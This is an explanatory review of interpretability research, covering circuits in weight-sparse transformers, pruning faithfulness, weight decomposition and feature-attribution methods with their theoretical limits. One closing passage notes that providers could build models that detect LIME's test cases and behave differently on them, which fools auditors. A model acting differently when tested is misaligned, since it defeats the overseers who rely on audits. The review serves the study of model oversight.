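Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, including the time spent removing by hand unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. In the bracket circuit, the researchers also removed some redundant parts and strengthened others to compensate. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, but the circuits differ widely in how many connections link their parts to the rest of the model.

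| Task | Connections of the parts described | Could someone find the circuit without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 in parts left out of the description | Probably not |

The last column gives Gao and colleagues' own judgement. That judgement matters because someone inspecting a model for unknown behaviour has no list of tasks to start from.

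### Costs, limits and bridges to dense models

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. For one common chip, Gao and colleagues cite speeds of about 989 trillion operations per second for solid blocks and about 60 trillion for everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but they expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the most capable models.

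Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still described this as a challenge in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Some later models have more weights in total, but not more nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million parameters to study how much findings about circuits depend on sparsity and on the extraction method. In its sparsest models, 90% of the weights are zero, which leaves roughly 40 million nonzero weights.

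Because of these drawbacks, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer, that convert between the two models' residual streams. During training, one model starts a calculation, a bridge converts the intermediate result, and the other model finishes the calculation. The training adjusts the sparse model so that the final prediction stays close to the dense model's.

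They then used a bridge to change the dense model's behaviour. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quotation mark. The bridge converted this into a change in the dense model's values, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they altered a channel that marks lines of code that should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

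These tests show that the dense model holds the information in a form the bridge can translate, but not that it computes the information in the same way as the sparse model. Two examples from four-layer models are also a small sample. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest building bridged models for narrow but important subjects, such as deception, instead of explaining everything a large model does.

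### Circuits that do not match the model

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model when the task was to match a pronoun to a name. When the task was to choose between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests suggested that many did not reflect what the full model was doing.

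One test applied the pruning procedure to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which is not a pattern in the stories. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was at least harder. But if pruning can find a small circuit for something a model never learned, finding one is weak evidence that the model works that way.

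Some nodes also changed their roles. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An attention layer that picked out the name in the full model attended equally to every token in the pruned one. It still worked because the few channels left in the circuit were nearly zero for everything except names.

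The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the examples used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was correct on 81% of those sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule.

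The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target accuracy. Many of these 77 gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender, so anyone who read one of them would have predicted the opposite of what the model does.

The critique applies to some of Gao and colleagues' evidence more than the rest. The errors on long lists happened in the complete model, so flawed pruning cannot have caused them, but the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends entirely on the pruning. The replication pruned nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Its author later suspected that averages might have been more faithful, although a circuit for matching pronouns would then have had about 100 nodes. The replication's author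 blames the pruning procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. A stricter test replaces the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value from another text, rather than with an average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass.

### Repairing the pruning

One fault comes from normalization, in which a transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Suppose ten units each push the score towards the right answer. If pruning removes eight of them along with many other nodes, the values in the stream become smaller, and normalization then multiplies the remaining values by a larger factor. The two remaining units can then have the same effect as all ten did. The replication prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model, which made the circuits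 much larger. In one model the circuits also generalized better to sentences with two people of the same gender, but in a smaller model they generalized worse.

Another fault is that errors can cancel. Suppose one unit adds 5 to a score for male names and another subtracts 5. Pruning can remove both without changing the output, so the circuit leaves out two units that each have a large effect in the full model. Removing only one of them would change the output and reveal the omission. A better test therefore removes many combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary looking for the combination that changes the output most.

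Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build this test into a method for dense models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model as a sum of simple parts. Each part computes one weighted sum of the inputs and adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the outputs. They train the parts, aiming for only a few to matter for any given text, and check during training that the output stays about the same when an adversary partly or completely removes any combination of the others.

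The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found were largely interpretable, and many of those in attention layers extended across several attention heads, the subunits into which such layers are usually divided. They also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The weights stay dense, but each prediction uses only a small share of the parts.

The replication's author proposed defining a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) makes such a comparison for transformers that classify images, although these models became sparse only after training. Zhang's circuits have to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Normalization cannot amplify the remaining values more than it would in the full model, and Zhang compares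 circuits only when they match their models equally well.

With these corrections, pruning did not make the circuits smaller. In the dense model, the circuit for one class of image, such as alligators, contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000, compared with the 12 nodes that close a string. After pruning set 70% or 90% of the weights to zero, the circuits contained between 15.6% and 15.9% of the nodes. They had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Without the limit on normalization, the pruned models' circuits would have looked smaller.

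Zhang also tested whether the circuits captured something real by pruning a model to 70% zeros without retraining, which made it worse at recognizing many classes. Restoring the deleted weights inside each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over all classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Zhang explains the difference from Gao and colleagues' result by arguing that training with sparse weights can organize a computation around the few connections available, while later pruning only thins out a computation organized for a dense network. This would also fit the digit classifier, which remained hard to follow after losing 98% of its weights. Alternatively, the 16-fold advantage of sparse training might shrink under Zhang's stricter rules. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no model trained sparse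 from the start.

### Rewriting dense weights as sparse ones

Besides deleting weights, one can make a trained model sparse by replacing each dense matrix with two sparse ones and a new layer of units between them, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. Suppose four inputs each connect to four outputs, and all 16 weights are 1. A single new unit can add up the inputs and pass the sum to all four outputs, which gives exactly the same result with only eight weights. Real matrices rarely simplify so neatly, so the method looks for the closest sparse approximation on typical data.

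Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with sparse versions that had 26.8 million nonzero weights in total. The approximation errors accumulated from layer to layer and gave a prediction loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero weights lowered the loss to 3.44, close to the 3.45 of a same-sized model that they trained with sparse weights from the start. Converting GPT-2 took less than 1% as much text as training that model, not counting GPT-2's original training text.

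Yan and colleagues then searched both models for circuits. On two of four tasks, the circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained sparse hardly reduced its performance, or even improved it, so the model did not depend on those nodes. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who got the opposite result when they removed circuits. But Yan and colleagues used different tasks, no activation sparsity and a simpler way of selecting nodes, and any of these could explain the difference.

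Rewriting takes little enough computation to try on much larger models. Yan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. The adjustment that GPT-2 needed makes the rewritten model partly a newly trained one, so it may not be faithful to the original. A short list of connections also does not guarantee that the new units have clear meanings. Yan and colleagues inspected six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities, and the other two to grammar or names.

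### Explaining one weight at a time

In a linear model, a reader can look up a single weight and say what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether this is ever possible in a transformer. Rather than search for circuits, they set one weight to zero, leave the others unchanged, and record where in a large body of text the predictions change.

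A separate language model looks at the places most affected and writes up to 100 short rules that might describe them, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch the weight back on only where the rule applies. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should make little difference. A weight passes if the rule accounts for at least 75% of the effect and the remaining text for at most 25%. The rule may cover no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would be uninformative.

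They tested two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from the replication, and two dense models, the replication's own and Pythia-70m, a small model trained on general text. The last column shows the strictest measure, which requires a rule to hold reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
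|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The middle two rows give the fairest comparison because these models have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The top and bottom rows also differ in other ways. For example, code is more regular than general text, which might make short rules easier to find.

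Scores in the dense models also depended more on the choice of text. Real differences between weights accounted for about 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia, where the rest was noise from the samples.

One hidden unit in the sparse code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights separate single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. A reader who knew only that the unit detects numbers would miss these distinctions.

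This test avoids the main fault of the circuit searches, because removing a single weight leaves the model almost unchanged, so the other units are unlikely to take on new roles. But it can miss weights that do the same job, since removing only one of them has little effect. The rules also cover only a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight that matters throughout a long string would fail the test. Even when a weight passes, the rule shows where it matters but not what it computes there, which in a linear model can be read from the weight itself.

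Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially easy to interpret, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true, but it makes the model seem better understood than it is. If 99% of the weights are zero, at least 99% count as explained even if nobody understands any of the others. Among the weights that have an effect, about 85% in the best model and 90% in the other sparse model failed the strict test.

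### Sparse activations with dense weights

Units can be readable without sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each MLP layer can be active for any one token. They had a language model describe what activates a unit, then use the description to predict whether the unit would be active in new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted stories equally well and 50% for guessing. A dense model of the same width scored 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from the sparse activations and not from having more units.

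Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small sets of units that could reproduce single predictions. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do next, 11 units were enough to keep 95% of the original probability of "eat". These units responded to things like hunger, named characters and verbs. In 15 other examples, the median was 12 units. Each search fitted a set of units to one prediction and set all other units to zero, as in the replication, so some of these circuits may also differ from the model's normal computation.

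Each unit has 256 weights from the residual stream and 256 back to it, and training sets none of them to zero. A reader can learn from examples what activates a unit, but cannot trace the cause through a handful of connections, as one can in the quote-closing circuit. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size in their weight-sparse models, but too much made it worse.

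## Attribution methods for large networks compared with reading the weights

Most networks in use are dense, and few of their owners will retrain them to make the connections easier to follow. People who have to explain such a network usually use an attribution method, which gives each input a number for its share in one output. The method runs on the trained model without changing its weights.

### The case for explaining a network after training

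Attribution methods work on any architecture, so a developer can train the most accurate model available and explain it later. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe this as the methods' attraction in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, although their conclusions are largely negative. Some methods only need to send inputs and see outputs, so they work even when a company keeps its weights secret. A weight-sparse transformer, by contrast, takes far more compute to train and run than a dense model of similar ability.

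Attribution may also be closer to what people want to know. In Räz's distinction between function and process, an input's influence is a property of the function a network computes. A rejected borrower who asks whether a higher income would have helped doesn't need to know which hidden units income passes through, and nobody needs to trace the connections if the answer can be measured from the outputs.

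Rudin objected that a separate explanation can be wrong about the model. An obvious first test of an explanation method is to try it on a model that people can already explain. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, ask how anyone can trust a method on a deep network if it fails on a linear model.

### Five attribution methods

Most methods compare a case with a baseline, such as all zeros or the average case. Here xᵢ is an input's value in the case and x′ᵢ is its value in the baseline.

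**Gradient times input** multiplies each input's influence for the case being explained by the input's value, or by its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, if the baseline isn't zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the influences of all the inputs.

**Occlusion** sets one input to its baseline, leaves the others unchanged and records how far the output falls. It needs an extra run of the network for every input, or for every patch of an image.

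**Integrated gradients** moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the case being explained. It averages each input's influence along the way and multiplies the average by the input's total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Starting from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time and note how much the output changes when each input's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In a formula,

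Shapley value of i = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that don't include i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. With 20 inputs there are more than a million values of v to compute, so SHAP, the usual software, works from a sample. SHAP also normally averages over many baseline cases instead of using one.

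**LIME** explains a network's output for one input by fitting a small linear model to the network's behavior near that input. For text, LIME makes 5,000 copies by default, deletes random words from each and runs the network on all of them (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more importance to copies with fewer deletions. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly a copy's importance falls as more words are deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the weight of the word "came" changes from negative to positive as the bandwidth grows.

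### What the methods return on a linear model

An input's influence in a linear model is its weight, so gradient times input gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Occlusion gives the same number, because resetting the input to x′ᵢ lowers the output by that amount. Integrated gradients also gives this number, because the input's average influence along the line from x′ to x is still wᵢ. Shapley values give it too, because each input's effect is the same whatever order the inputs are changed in.

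In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove this agreement for gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and two related methods when the baseline is zero. They also observed it in a very shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly. Garreau and von Luxburg state the corresponding result for Shapley values, with each input's average as the baseline.

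For the running example, score = −2 + 1.2a − 0.8b + 0.1c at a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, all four methods give the contributions worked out earlier (2.4, −0.8 and 0.3) when the baseline is zero. When the baseline is the typical applicant (a = 1, b = 2, c = 3), they give 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The contribution of c is zero because this applicant has the typical value of c, so someone who saw only these last three numbers could not tell whether c matters in the model.

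Even for a logistic model, the methods agree only when applied to the score. If the output is the probability and the baseline is zero, gradient times input attributes 0.60 to input a, integrated gradients attributes 0.45 and occlusion attributes 0.40.

LIME gives nearly the same answer for text. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, on a linear model, it gives each word a score of approximately the word's weight times its value, which depends on how often the word occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. For images, LIME replaces whole regions rather than single pixels. When the replacement colour is black, a region's score is each pixel's weight times its value, summed over the region, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021). A region that is already black therefore gets zero, however large its weights are.

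LIME's default version for tables of numbers can give badly wrong results. It divides each input's values into ranges, four by default, and considers only whether an altered case falls in the same range as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that on a linear model, LIME's result for an input is the input's weight times the average distance from the mean of the case's range to the means of the other ranges.

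Suppose an input has a weight of 1.2, its values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the case has a value of 1. With four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the case is in the third. The mean of that range minus each of the others gives 10, 5 and −5, which average 3.33. LIME multiplies this by the weight and returns 4, as it would for any value between 0 and 5. With five ranges, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the case is in the middle one. The differences now average zero, so LIME returns zero whatever the weight is. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg with ten inputs, the whole explanation disappeared when they changed from four ranges to five.

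### One ReLU unit and four methods

A single hidden unit is enough to make the other methods disagree. Take

y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

at a = 2 and b = 1, with a baseline of zero for both. The output is 2, and at the baseline it is 0.

| Method | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
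| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The unit is active in this case, so both inputs have an influence of 1, and multiplying by their values gives 2 and 1. For occlusion, setting a to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting b to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. The first two rows agree only because of the numbers chosen. If the unit subtracted 1.5 instead of 1, occlusion would give only 1.5 for a, because the unit would switch off before a reached zero.

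On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the unit stays off for the first third. The average influence of each input is therefore two thirds, and multiplying by the input values gives 1.33 for a and 0.67 for b. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b then raises it to 2. If b comes first, it changes nothing and a then raises the output by 2. The averages are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

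Each of the two inputs can be on or off, so there are four cases for LIME to fit. If it counts them equally, it also returns 1.5 and 0.5. If it halves a case's importance for each input that is off, it returns 1.67 and 0.67.

None of these numbers is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Occlusion shows what would happen if a alone were missing. The influence of 1, before any multiplication, shows the effect of a small change in a. Integrated gradients divides the whole rise from the baseline among the inputs by assuming that they grow together, while Shapley values divide it by assuming that they arrive one at a time in random order. A borrower or a doctor would probably not ask about the inputs in either of these last two ways.

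Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe all of these methods as ways of fitting a linear model to a network, each in a different neighbourhood around the case being explained. They prove that no such model can fit well in every neighbourhood unless the network is linear. They also tested the methods on a network with three hidden layers that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When the test replaced unimportant inputs with zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When it added small random changes instead, plain gradients and gradients averaged over nearby points did best. A good result in such a test may therefore show only that the test and the method change the inputs in the same way.

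When inputs are correlated, SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in the inputs outside S when computing v(S). In the two-ruler example, the model y = 2x₁ ignores the second ruler. The average reading is 8 and both rulers now read 10, so the output is 4 above average. One version of SHAP draws missing readings independently of the known ones, and gives 4 to the first ruler and 0 to the second. Another fills in a missing reading with the value predicted from the known one. Knowing either reading alone then raises the expected output by 4, so each ruler gets 2. The first version shows which inputs the model uses, while the second shows which inputs carry information about its output. Haufe's correction of linear weights involves the same choice.

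### A theorem about complete and linear methods

The last two rows of the table add up to 2, the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to this difference. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties, which many users see as signs of reliability.

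Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods with both properties can be no better than guessing on some basic questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness alone forces the attribution to equal the output at the case minus the output at the baseline, whatever the network does close to the case. The following four networks have a baseline of 0 and a case of x = 2.

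| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Influence at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first three have the same attribution, but raising x raises the output of the first, leaves that of the second unchanged and lowers that of the third. The fourth has an attribution of zero, although its output is the most sensitive to x.

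For networks with more inputs, the proof uses linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues choose how the output responds to one input near the case, then bend the function farther away to give the attribution any value they like. Two networks can therefore respond in opposite ways near the case and have the same attribution, so a test based only on the attribution can't distinguish them. In the worst case, the test's chance of detecting a rising output when there is one, plus its chance of ruling one out when there isn't, is at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

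The theorem requires a class of models that can bend in this way, as ReLU networks can, and a baseline outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A linear model cannot bend, so if its attribution is 2 for an input 2 above the baseline, the weight is 1 and the influence is 1 everywhere. The attribution loses this information only when the input equals its baseline.

A worst case might be rare among networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising the input raised the output on average, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients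 were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

These results matter because people read attributions as influences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. The fourth network shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

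Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For the four networks above, running each one at x = 1.9 and x = 2.1 is enough to see whether it rises, falls or stays flat. For a larger question, such as whether ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect a model, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% from changes of up to 5% with over 90% probability and no false positives. This assumes that the model's output never changes faster than its inputs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together, so the method suits narrow questions.

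### Explanations and simple functions

Bilodeau's theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which always gives the effect of a small enough change. Günther and colleagues object that the user doesn't know how small the change must be. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex set, using a precise definition of complexity from learning theory. If the function could be any smooth curve, its slope at one point gives no useful information about the rest of the curve, which can turn immediately. But if the slope can change by at most 1 per unit of input, a slope of 2 at that point means that half a unit away the slope is between 1.5 and 2.5.

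They prove similar results for other methods. For example, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees, but not about decision trees whose depth is unlimited. They suspect that, in general, a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple, which would mean that attribution works best on simple models, where it is least needed.

"Simple" here means smooth or shallow, which is different from having few weights. The earlier ten-layer network that folds the range from 0 to 1 has only 40 weights, but its slope changes sign more than a thousand times. Sparse weights alone would not make its gradients informative.

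Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could state how far each explanation holds. For a small ReLU network, developers could use the linear regions described earlier to do this.

### Tests on large language models

Attribution in language models has a further practical problem, because deleting an input word or replacing it with a blank can produce a text unlike any in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: it must predict the effect of changing the input, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while people delete whole words, and methods that delete words fail the second. A developer can meet the second condition by including masked texts in training, but attribution then loses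 its main advantage of working on any existing model.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison, notes that SHAP takes a lot of computation on long texts, which limits its use at scale.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 input features from a sparse autoencoder with the measured effects of steering, which means changing a network's internal values while it runs. For a linear probe, a linear classifier of such internal values, SHAP and integrated gradients gave identical results, as the algebra for linear models requires. The importance they assigned to a feature had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of its effect, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was practically zero (−0.054). The probe's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of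 0.410. When a network with hidden layers replaced the linear probe, the attributions again predicted size slightly and did not reliably predict direction.

Attributions and weights probably differ on direction for the same reason that contribution differs from influence. A feature with a positive weight gets a negative attribution when its value is below the baseline, although raising that value would still raise the output. When the weights of a linear model are available, they are therefore a better guide than attributions to which way an input pushes the output.

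An attribution method cannot be describing what a network's weights compute if its output stays the same when the weights change. Barez and colleagues point out in their survey that some attribution methods hardly react to changes in a model's parameters, and others react to changes in the input that make no difference to the model.

### Attribution graphs

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model first works out that a film's director was born in Lyon and then answers "France", the question may affect the answer mainly through the word "Lyon". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for such steps by building a graph of how tokens influence later tokens, using an existing attribution method for the links. On two sets of questions, with Llama 3 8B and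 Qwen 3 8B, the graph beat attributing the answer directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The tests measured how the output changed when researchers altered the input, so they favour methods suited to that kind of change. They also only compare one attribution with another, so they don't show how accurate either one is.

Edge attribution patching attributes an output to connections inside the network. It scores each connection by multiplying a gradient by the difference between two values, one from the original text and one from an altered text. This is gradient times input with the altered text as the baseline. Scoring all the connections takes two forward runs and one backward run, while testing them by replacing their values takes a separate run for each connection. The approximation can miss connections that matter. For example, both gradients of ReLU(a + b − 1) are zero at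 (0, 0) because the unit is off, but changing the inputs to (2, 1) raises the output to 2.

The parts of these graphs are often whole layers or attention heads, which have no clear meaning by themselves. Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore builds its graphs in a sparse substitute for the model. According to Barez and colleagues, the substitute keeps the original attention layers but replaces the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

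For one prompt, the method fixes the attention shares and the scaling factors at the values they had in that run. It also blocks indirect effects that pass through other features. What remains between two features is linear, so a simple formula gives the strength of a link:

link = activity of the first feature × sum of its weights into the second

The link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times the sum of its weights to the second, taken over every layer the first feature writes to. If a feature has an activity of 2 and reaches another through two layers with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the link is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.8. This is weight times input value, as in a linear model. Attribution methods that disagree on ReLU units don't disagree on these links, because the path between the two features is linear.

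The method simplifies the model in two ways to make the links readable. It uses transcoders that only approximate the MLP layers, so the graph may omit part of the computation or include something the model doesn't compute. It also holds the attention shares fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another, which was half of the explanation in the quote-closing circuit. Although few features are active at a time, a graph can still be so large that researchers have to prune it and merge its parts to follow it.

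Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature's value in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Graphs rarely score perfectly on such tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and note that the rest can include unusual cases and backup mechanisms. These may matter most to someone looking for rare failures.

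### Sparse weights and attribution side by side

Reading the weights of a one-layer model takes no extra work and gives everything that attribution would. Reading them directly is impractical in a large dense network, so the alternatives are to use attribution or a different model. The figures for sparse transformers come from Gao and colleagues.

| | Sparse weights | Attribution to inputs | Attribution graphs |
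|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A model trained or rewritten to have few connections, and access to its weights | A finished model, usually a baseline, and either its gradients or many runs | Access to internal values and a trained sparse substitute |
| Covers | Every case in a one-layer model; one task or one weight at a time in a transformer | One output for one case | One prompt |
| Costs | Almost nothing in a one-layer model; 100 to 1,000 times the computing power in a transformer, and about a day of work per circuit | From one run backwards to thousands of runs per case | Training the substitute, then pruning and interpreting each graph |
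| Checks | Arithmetic in a one-layer model; ablation and new test cases in a transformer | Changing the inputs and running the model again | Changing features in the original model |
| Meaning of a zero | The connection never carries anything | The input gets no share of this output, but may still influence it | The substitute has no direct link for this prompt |

A user who receives only an attribution also has to trust whoever produced it. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that dishonest providers can manipulate many explanation methods, and that auditors struggle to detect this afterwards. LIME, for example, tests a model on artificial cases, so a provider could build a model that recognizes those cases and treats them differently from real applicants. A provider has little opportunity to do this with a published scorecard of six whole numbers, because anyone can recompute a decision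 from it, provided that the scorecard is the model actually in use.

The two approaches can also support each other. Barez and colleagues describe work in which sparser attention patterns meant that fewer parts carried influence from one feature to another, which made the attribution graphs easier to analyse.
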